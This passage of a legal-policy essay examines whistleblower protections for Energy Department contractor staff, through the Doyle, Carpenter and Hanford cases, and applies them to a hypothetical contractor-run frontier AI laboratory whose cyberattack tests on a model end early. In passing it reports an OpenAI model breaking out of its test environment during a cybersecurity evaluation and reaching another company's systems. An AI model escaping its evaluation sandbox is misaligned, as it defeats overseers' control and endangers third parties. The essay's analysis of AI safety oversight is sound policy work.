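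After the journal put the article online, a scientist in the weapons program complained that it might contain secrets. Scott Gibbs, a senior manager, said he then heard that a House Armed Services Committee staff member had raised the same concern. On February 7, three trained reviewers told the laboratory's classification officer, Daniel Gerth, that they had found nothing secret in the article. Gerth overruled them and declared it classified. DOE's classification office and the State Department later agreed with him. The journal's editor said that nobody at Los Alamos tried to have the article withdrawn.

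The government has not said publicly what the secret was. The center's best guess is that it was a passing reference to Israel's nuclear arsenal, which American officials do not acknowledge.

The laboratory ordered Doyle to bring in his personal computer so that security staff could erase the drafts he had worked on at home. He refused at first but gave in. He lost a day's pay, his work travel and, for 30 days, his Q clearance. He also lost his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs, a step Gibbs called part of a routine review of who needed access.

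Doyle filed a Part 708 complaint in November 2013, without a lawyer. The National Nuclear Security Administration dismissed it, partly because the article had disclosed classified information. In *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), Poli Marmolejos, director of DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, disagreed with that reason. He held that Part 708's exclusion for classified information applies only to secrets revealed in the course of a protected disclosure, and that publishing a journal article isn't one. Oddly, this means an employee loses the right to complain by sending a secret to the wrong member of Congress, but not by publishing it in a journal.

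It did not help Doyle, because publishing the article was not protected either. His best argument was that he had told managers Gerth had misapplied the classification rules. Marmolejos upheld the dismissal, ruling that "a debatable assertion that an official misapplied classification guidance" did not reveal a substantial violation.

The office was more generous in 2026 to Addam Pack, the safety manager in Idaho, requiring only that his reading of the disputed hearing rules be reasonable. Three trained reviewers had agreed with Doyle, so his belief was probably reasonable too. DOE could reply that its classification office had settled the matter, and that a mistake about one article is not necessarily a substantial violation. Those are fair points, but the office decided Doyle's case without an investigation or a hearing.

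Mark S. Zaid, P.C.'s *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014), an appeal to the Secretary of Energy, argued that the violation was substantial because a presidential order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment. The order also restricts reclassifying information the government has already released. Because of the secrecy, Doyle and his lawyer could not discuss the article with each other, according to a newspaper column attached to the appeal. DOE rejected the appeal.

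Los Alamos had already laid Doyle off on July 8, 2014, two weeks after Marmolejos's ruling and one day after the center asked federal officials about the case. A spokesman said the laboratory lacked funding for Doyle's area of expertise and that the layoff was unrelated to his writing.

Some evidence supports the laboratory. Doyle's former supervisor, Richard Wallace, described him as well respected but said that money for his kind of work had been hard to find. Zaid replied that Doyle was the only person in a group of 50 to lose his job, and put the odds of this at 2 percent. That figure would be right only if the laboratory had chosen at random, and Doyle would have been the obvious choice if his specialty was the only one without funding. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* reports that the laboratory laid off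 only 14 of its more than 10,000 employees in 2014. So few layoffs make a general budget crisis a less convincing explanation, though the group campaigns against nuclear weapons and had worked with Doyle.

The best evidence would be the laboratory's records of how it chose Doyle for the layoff, and his second complaint might have led to their disclosure. That complaint was stronger than the first because taking part in a Part 708 case is protected, even if the employee loses. The timing of the layoff would have helped him show that his first complaint contributed to it, and the laboratory would then have had the burden of proof.

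DOE accepted Doyle's second complaint in November 2014. *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* (Jacobson, 2015) reports that mediation began in January 2015 and that Doyle wanted 18 to 24 months' severance pay rather than the three and a half months offered. The contractor asked the hearings office to dismiss the case in August 2015. The office's list of decisions from the end of 2015 onward includes no ruling on it, so the two sides may have settled.

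Doyle also never got the independent investigation he expected. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that September that Frank Klotz, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, had asked the inspector general to look into the dismissal. Twenty-nine policy experts, scientists and former laboratory employees then urged the inspector general to examine the article's classification as well, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Letter to Secretary Moniz and Inspector General Friedman on Dr. Doyle Case* (2014). Almost a year later, in *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, Doyle (2015) complained to the Secretary that no one had investigated his dismissal.

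The inspector general did investigate the classification office. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015) identified six misclassified documents. One was an article whose history matches that of Doyle's. The inspector general blamed its release on the classification officer, who had not given reviewers the guidance they needed. The officer had also used an unclassified computer system to write a paper on a classified subject and had not reported it. Senior managers had dismissed complaints about him as the work of disgruntled employees. Gerth, who had retired by then, called the findings "technically inaccurate".

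These findings support Doyle's claim that he acted in good faith, but not his claim that the article contained no secrets. The inspector general's spokeswoman said the office did not try to determine whether Los Alamos classified too much, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrets got loose at nuclear weapons laboratory, an auditor says*. An internal Los Alamos review in 2013 had found that both sides acted in good faith and that nobody had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom, though it called the confusion over the rules unacceptable.

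The record doesn't prove that Los Alamos classified the article to punish its author, and the agreement of two federal departments is evidence that it did not. Researchers could still reasonably conclude that getting approval before publishing would not protect them.

### Shawn Carpenter and the stolen files

Carpenter's job at Sandia was to detect intruders in its computer networks. In 2004 he traced a group of hackers to computers abroad and found stolen documents on subjects such as troop movements and body armor. His managers told him to concern himself only with Sandia's networks. He gave his findings to federal investigators, including the FBI, and Sandia fired him.

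Sandia accused Carpenter of insubordination and of breaking the law by hacking into the intruders' computers. He said the insubordination was his refusal to obey an order not to tell anyone about serious breaches of national security, according to FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007).

He sued for wrongful dismissal in a New Mexico state court. On February 13, 2007, the jury found that Sandia had violated a public policy in favor of reporting stolen security information to the appropriate federal officials, and awarded him $350,000 for psychological stress and $4.3 million in punitive damages. The Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Hacker Gets $4 Million* (2007) reported that the jurors found Sandia's handling of his dismissal "malicious, willful, reckless, wanton, fraudulent or in bad faith". Sandia said it was disappointed and considering an appeal.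 It maintained that employees who cross clear boundaries in a national security setting should face consequences.

Sandia had a serious argument that an employer needs to be able to stop an analyst who breaks into foreign computers without permission, because he could alert the hackers, ruin an investigation or cause a diplomatic dispute. It is less certain that the boundary was clear. Schneier's *Interview with Sandia Whistleblower* quotes an interview in which Carpenter said he had regularly used similar methods to recover stolen Sandia password files, and that DOE's computer security center had received his reports. In any case, Sandia could have told him to stop hacking without forbidding him to tell the FBI what he already knew.

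Part 708 would probably not have protected Carpenter's report to the FBI, which does not oversee DOE sites. The 1999 defense program does list the FBI, and theft of military documents violates the law. But Carpenter would have had to show that his work counted as a defense activity, and Sandia could have objected if he had not first asked the inspector general for advice. Even if he had won, he would have depended on the Secretary to sue for damages.

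State law gave him a far better remedy, but a Sandia employee today might not be able to use it. When a scientist named Oakes sued over his dismissal from the laboratory, Sandia's operator argued that key state claims do not apply on the federal land where the laboratory is based, according to the Weapons Complex Monitor.

### Differing professional opinions

Many disagreements at a laboratory involve no wrongdoing. Two engineers may disagree, for example, about whether a tank's design provides enough mixing. DOE Order 442.2, issued in 2011, lets DOE and contractor employees contest a decision in such cases by submitting a "differing professional opinion" on technical issues that affect the environment, safety or health.

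Employees are expected to try the normal channels first. If those fail, the employee explains in writing what the current position is, why it is wrong and what could happen as a result. A DOE manager checks that the issue qualifies. A panel of technical experts then studies it and advises a senior official, who decides. The employee can appeal.

This process would have suited Walter Tamosaitis's dispute at Hanford better than a retaliation case did, because the panel can consider whether the waste would mix properly. The employee also doesn't have to accuse anyone, which makes it easier to keep working with colleagues. The process would not have helped Doyle or Carpenter, since neither nuclear policy nor computer security is an environmental, safety or health issue. DOE still makes the final decision, and it may want the project finished.

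There is little public evidence of how often employees use the process or how often using it changes a decision. DOE's guide to reporting safety concerns mentions neither the process nor the defense program, so some employees may not know that the process exists.

The order forbids retaliation, but an employee who loses her job after submitting an opinion would still need Part 708 or another law to be reinstated. Marmolejos's ruling against Doyle suggests that this could be difficult. If a debatable claim about classification rules does not reveal a substantial violation, a contractor could argue that a debatable claim about engineering does not either. A scientist who politely writes that she is not alleging any violation could give the contractor a defense. She would be safer if she also named the rule she thinks the design breaks, or described the injury it could cause.

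## What these rules would do for researchers at a contractor-run AI laboratory

The rules for DOE contractors would protect an AI researcher fairly well if she reported fraud or a violation of a safety regulation. They would protect her much less if she thought a model might be dangerous but could not yet prove it, which is probably the more likely situation at a laboratory building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

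A government-owned, contractor-run frontier AI laboratory is still hypothetical. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as people at any intellectual task, with multiyear contracts for leading AI companies. It did not call for a government-owned laboratory. DOE's actual program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. According to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), after a year the program had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and had secured $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners.

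Some people working on the mission already have the protections described earlier. Idaho National Laboratory, which a contractor runs, leads a group of 32 partners applying AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. Its employees can use Part 708, and Section 211 might well cover a warning that an AI system had made a reactor design unsafe. The staff of a private AI developer are in a weaker position, because Part 708 covers them only if the developer has a DOE contract or subcontract for work directly related to a site that DOE owns or leases. A developer that only gives DOE access to its models might not qualify.

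### Tests that ended early

Suppose a company runs a DOE-owned AI laboratory under a management and operating contract. The laboratory has built a new model and plans to run 40 tests over six weeks to see whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human help. After two weeks and 15 tests, a manager stops the testing so that other DOE sites can start using the model on schedule. In two of those tests, the model broke into a simulated network that the previous model had failed to breach.

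The researcher in charge thinks the other 25 tests might have revealed something worse. She emails her manager and the DOE official who oversees the contract, asking them to withdraw the model until she has finished. Three weeks later the company dismisses her.

Her concern is plausible. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

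Section 211 probably would not protect her. It covers reports about the Energy Reorganization Act and the Atomic Energy Act, and neither act regulates a model's ability to attack computers. She could try the last item in the section's list of protected activities, which covers help with "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the two acts. But under some decisions, a report must relate definitively and specifically to nuclear safety, and hers does not. The section also might not cover the company, because DOE would have little reason to indemnify a contractor against nuclear accidents at a site with no nuclear material.

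If an existing nuclear laboratory took on the AI work, its operator would probably be a covered employer. On OSHA's broad reading, Section 211 would then protect the researcher if she reported electrical cords lying across the server room floor, but not if she reported the cyberattack tests.

Section 211 could apply if the tests concerned nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts who may receive information about weapons design. A researcher who reported that the model was giving such information to users without clearances might be reporting a violation of the act.

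### A danger nobody has finished measuring

The researcher easily meets the first conditions of Part 708. She works at a DOE-owned site, and the rule lists both her employer and the DOE official as recipients. It is harder to show that the subject of her report qualifies. Part 708 covers substantial violations of a law, rule or regulation, and the laboratory's test plan is none of these. Unless some regulation required the tests, she would have to show that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger.

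Judges consider how likely the harm is, when it might happen and how bad it would be. The timing and severity help her, because DOE's sites are already using the model and an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people. But she cannot say how likely an attack is, because her manager ended the tests that might have shown this. The contractor could argue that her fears were speculative, relying on a gap in the evidence that it had created.

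A judge should be reluctant to accept that argument. Curtis Hall, the Hanford technician, lost partly because he had not tried to find out whether the part that worried him was safe, whereas this researcher was investigating her concern when her manager stopped her. Still, no rule requires the judge to count the missing tests against the contractor.

The test is also a poor fit for rare disasters. A loose scaffold with a 10 percent chance of killing one worker this year would cause 0.1 deaths on average. An AI model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 2,000 people would cause 0.2, twice as many. A judge would very likely call the scaffold a substantial and specific danger but might well dismiss the attack as improbable.

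Her wording could therefore decide the case. An email saying that the laboratory is moving too fast and the model is frightening would probably not be a protected disclosure. She would do better to describe the two successful break-ins, list the 25 missing tests, name the networks the model can now reach, and explain what it could do to them. If her manager had told DOE that the tests were complete, she should also report that, because it might be fraud.

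She could also allege gross mismanagement. The company would reply that experts could disagree about the decision to end the tests, much as DOE treated James Doyle's complaint about classification as a debatable assertion.

A researcher who refused to approve the model's release would still have to show that a reasonable person would see a substantial risk of serious injury.

If she won, the judge could give her back her job and salary, but the other 25 tests might still not be run. Unlike Section 211, Part 708 does not ban delaying action on a hazard while a retaliation case is pending, and the laboratory might have replaced the model before her case ended.

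### What Section 4712 would add

Section 4712 also covers substantial and specific dangers to the public, so the researcher would face the same uncertainty there. The section would help her most if the government had made the tests a legal or contractual requirement.

If a regulation required all 40 tests before anyone used the model, the researcher could report a violation of a rule related to a federal contract. She would not have to show that the violation was substantial or that the model was dangerous. If only the contract required the tests, her position would be slightly weaker, because Section 4712 does not list a simple breach of contract. But if a manager knowingly skipped most of the required tests, she would have good evidence of gross mismanagement. If the company then billed DOE for the full set, the False Claims Act might also apply.

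Her email to the DOE official would be a safer basis for the claim than the one to her manager, which is protected only if his job includes dealing with misconduct. If DOE did not help her, she could eventually sue the company and ask for a jury trial.

On July 20, 2026, the House passed a bill that would strengthen these protections (Congressional Record, 2026). It would protect contractor employees who refuse an order to break a law or regulation related to the contract, and prevent employers from using arbitration agreements to keep these cases out of court. The Senate had passed its own version by unanimous consent in May, according to wtfvote.us' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), and Newsroom America reported that the House listed the Senate's version for floor action on November 30.

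The House bill would also deny federal officials any authority to request a reprisal, and would have inspectors general propose discipline for those who did. At Hanford, DOE staff encouraged the removal of Walter Tamosaitis. The provision could matter a great deal at an AI laboratory, where the government would be the main customer for the model. But the bill would not protect a researcher who refused to release an undertested model unless releasing it was illegal.

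### If the facts were different

If the model's test results were classified, the researcher could take them to a cleared manager or to cleared staff of the inspector general. Sending them to her senator could end her Part 708 claim. The separate program for defense work might let her approach the FBI, but she would need evidence of something like a violation or gross mismanagement, not just evidence that the model was dangerous.

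Neither Part 708 nor Section 4712 protects a disclosure to a journalist. Section 211 sometimes does, but only for nuclear concerns. If the article prompted the company to dismiss a researcher, her earlier emails to DOE might still support a claim. The company would argue that it had dismissed her only for the leak.

**A report to an outside evaluator.** AI developers sometimes let outside organizations test their models, and a researcher might tell the evaluator that her own tests had ended early. Part 708 does not list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Addam Pack's reports to a private safety hotline counted only because the hotline worked for his employer. It is doubtful that a report to an evaluator the laboratory had hired only to test the model would count. A report to a federal evaluator from another department would count under Part 708 only if the evaluator was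 responsible for overseeing operations at the site.

A researcher's rights could differ considerably depending on which department owned the laboratory, even if the work and the model were the same. Part 708 would not apply at a Defense Department laboratory, so she would have to rely on 10 U.S.C. 4701, the counterpart of Section 4712 for Defense Department and NASA contractors. At a Commerce Department laboratory, she could use Section 4712. If an intelligence agency owned the laboratory, she probably could not use either section, and the law for intelligence contractors does not provide for a jury trial.

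A recent executive order complicates reports to Congress. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that the order of November 20 requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, and to follow the White House's instructions on what to withhold. The order also says agencies should consider ending the contracts of companies that do not comply. An executive order cannot repeal Section 4712, which protects employees who go to Congress themselves. But if a committee could not get the test results from the company, it would need the researcher more, and a company afraid of losing its contract would have more reason to find out who had talked.

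### Laws written for AI staff

The case for a separate law became prominent in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked almost $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

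California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law protects warnings of danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the act itself, for example by ignoring the safety framework it published.

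SB 53 covers the researcher's type of job, but it might not apply at her workplace. It generally would not apply in a federal enclave, because almost every enclave is older than the law. Outside an enclave, the contractor could argue that the state was regulating a federal operation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could rule out many concerns about a model that DOE itself was using.

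A federal law would avoid the enclave problem. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, and the bill went to the Senate's labor committee. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to LegisTrack. Since it would apply to practically any employer in commerce, it should cover a company running a government laboratory. According to CongressDocket's summary, employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their supervisors, and could complain to the Department of Labor if they faced retaliation. If they had no final decision after 180 days, they could sue. An employee who won could get double back pay, and the employer could not force the case into arbitration.

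The bill would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its best feature, and note that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. They are right that it is much broader than SB 53. DOE's experience is less encouraging, because Part 708 uses nearly the same phrase and employees have lost cases over how likely the harm was. Under the bill, the researcher could easily show that a cyberattack would be serious, but she would still struggle to show that one was likely.

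Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protections in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft had its own whistleblower protections.

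The bill might still help whistleblowers, even though it doesn't mention retaliation. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. If the laboratory committed to 40 tests in its framework and a manager stopped at 15, the researcher could report a violation of federal law under Part 708 or Section 4712. Pack won in a similar way, by pointing to missing records.

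It is less clear whether the bill would cover a government laboratory. Its duties for large developers depend on revenue and spending, including more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. A company set up to run one laboratory might count the government's money toward both, but that question is unsettled. Like SB 53, the bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It would also block new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That list does not include retaliation, so SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, but employees would have fewer state requirements under which to report violations.

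In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three senators were also working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

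| Measure | Whom it protects | Which AI concerns | Contractor on federal land | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on safety risks | Catastrophic dangers; violations of the act | Doubtful, especially in an enclave | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, including to national security; violations; security vulnerabilities | Yes | Introduced May 2025; similar amendment to the defense bill offered June 2026 |
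| FRONTIER Act | Nobody directly | Would create duties whose violation employees could report under other laws | Unclear | Introduced July 2026 |
| Changes to Section 4712 | Contractors, their employees and former employees | Existing subjects, plus refusal to obey illegal orders | Yes | Senate passed its version in May 2026, House passed its own in July |

### Designing the rules for a new laboratory

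If Congress created such a laboratory, it could write the whistleblower rules into the same law, and DOE's experience suggests that it should. DOE tried to put an expiry date on Part 708 in 2026, and a department eager to release a model would have more reason than usual to weaken such a rule.

The law should also say what researchers may report. The most useful step would probably be to require the laboratory to write down its tests before starting them and to record who ended any test early and why. An employee could then report a missing record, which is much easier to prove than the probability of a disaster. For dangers that no test plan anticipated, Congress could add a category for catastrophic AI risk that covers very large possible harms even when their probability is low or unknown. Congress should not copy the exclusion for lawful federal activity from SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act,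 because it would cover most of what a government laboratory does.

Researchers need to be able to report concerns to somebody who has no stake in finishing the model. DOE's employee concerns programs sometimes sent complaints back to the contractor, whereas the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board investigated Tamosaitis's letter itself. A similar board for AI would need technical staff with security clearances and the right to see test results. It should also be able to keep a model out of use for a few weeks while testing is completed, a power the Safety Board lacked. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verification organizations would have access to unredacted records and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It would make sense for a researcher to report to these organizations if the law protected her for doing so.

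Another department should decide the retaliation complaint. The eCFR text of Part 708 already lets the Secretary of Energy ask a different federal agency to investigate a complaint, but the employee cannot insist on it. Sending the cases to the Department of Labor, as Grassley's bill would, is simpler.

Orders also have to be enforceable. C. Lawrence Cornett could not make DOE enforce his Part 708 award. A law for AI staff should let employees go to court, as Section 211 and Section 4712 do. It should also compensate them for lost stock as well as lost salary, because an AI company might staff the laboratory with people who own shares in its commercial business. Reinstatement would be a poor remedy for someone who had lost several million dollars in equity.

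The contract should bar the company from billing the government for settlements of strong complaints. Section 4712 already restricts such reimbursement, but under Part 708 a contractor can often settle at DOE's expense. Extending the restriction to every retaliation claim would cost the government nothing, although some companies might ask for a higher fee.

Finally, an independent reviewer should regularly ask staff whether they feel free to raise concerns, using the same questions each time, which DOE's reviewers failed to do at Hanford. At an AI laboratory with 2,000 employees, a survey could show that 80 percent felt able to speak even if nobody on an eight-person testing team did. Publishing results for so small a team would expose its members, so outsiders would need to interview them in confidence.

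### Objections

A full record of the researcher's tests might serve as instructions for a cyberattack, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. But she could report that the laboratory ran 15 of 40 tests, and that the model crossed a certain threshold in two, without giving the details. DOE let Dean Dennis explain the secret parts of his complaint in person, but this took a long time to arrange. A new laboratory should therefore have investigators with security clearances ready before anyone complains.

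The burden of the rules depends mostly on how much delay they cause. Retaliation law by itself forbids the company to punish a researcher for asking it to stop a model, but does not let her stop it. A board that could order more tests would be a heavy burden if it did so often, particularly if a foreign competitor were close behind. In this example, finishing the tests would take four weeks. The manager might reasonably decide that the model was worth the risk, but he should have to write down his reasons.

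Some employees would misuse the rules. A researcher expecting a bad review could send an alarming email shortly beforehand and then claim to be a whistleblower. If she were then dismissed, the timing would help her show that the email contributed to the decision. A company with written evidence that her work had been poor for months should still win. Kiewit lost to Pack largely because it had no such records. Managers at a young, fast-moving AI laboratory could keep them, though they may not do so now.

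Disagreement presented as danger is harder to deal with. The Fifth Circuit worried about engineers who lose an argument and then claim protection, and this problem could be more serious at a frontier AI laboratory. Some staff may think that building more capable models is dangerous in itself, so they could complain about nearly any decision. Protecting every such opinion would make it very hard for managers to dismiss anyone who had expressed one, but protecting none would exclude some of the most important warnings.

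A reasonable compromise would protect a researcher who reports specific facts about a particular model, while still letting managers overrule her. General objections could go to a technical panel like the one DOE uses for differing professional opinions. DOE would need to state that concerns about dangerous AI capabilities qualify for that process.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear whistleblowers can often cite a numerical limit. The Hanford pipefitters had a pressure rating for their valves, and Pack had a noise limit in decibels. These limits come from decades of engineering and accidents. AI researchers have few equivalents, and a model that fails to break into a network in one test might succeed in the next with better instructions. A judge would therefore have much less to compare the researchers' fears with.

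Part 708 protection also depends on work connected with a DOE site. That makes sense for radioactive waste stored underground at Hanford, but a model is much easier to move. A contractor could train one at a DOE laboratory, copy it to a commercial data center and sell access from there. An employee working only on the commercial version might have no claim, even though the danger would be the same.

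Few employers need a plutonium chemist, but a good AI researcher can usually find another job if her clearance and reputation survive. She may therefore fear dismissal less than losing her equity or being sued over a confidentiality agreement, and Part 708 was not written with those threats in mind. She may also resign instead of complaining, and the laboratory would then lose the person who knew which tests were missing.
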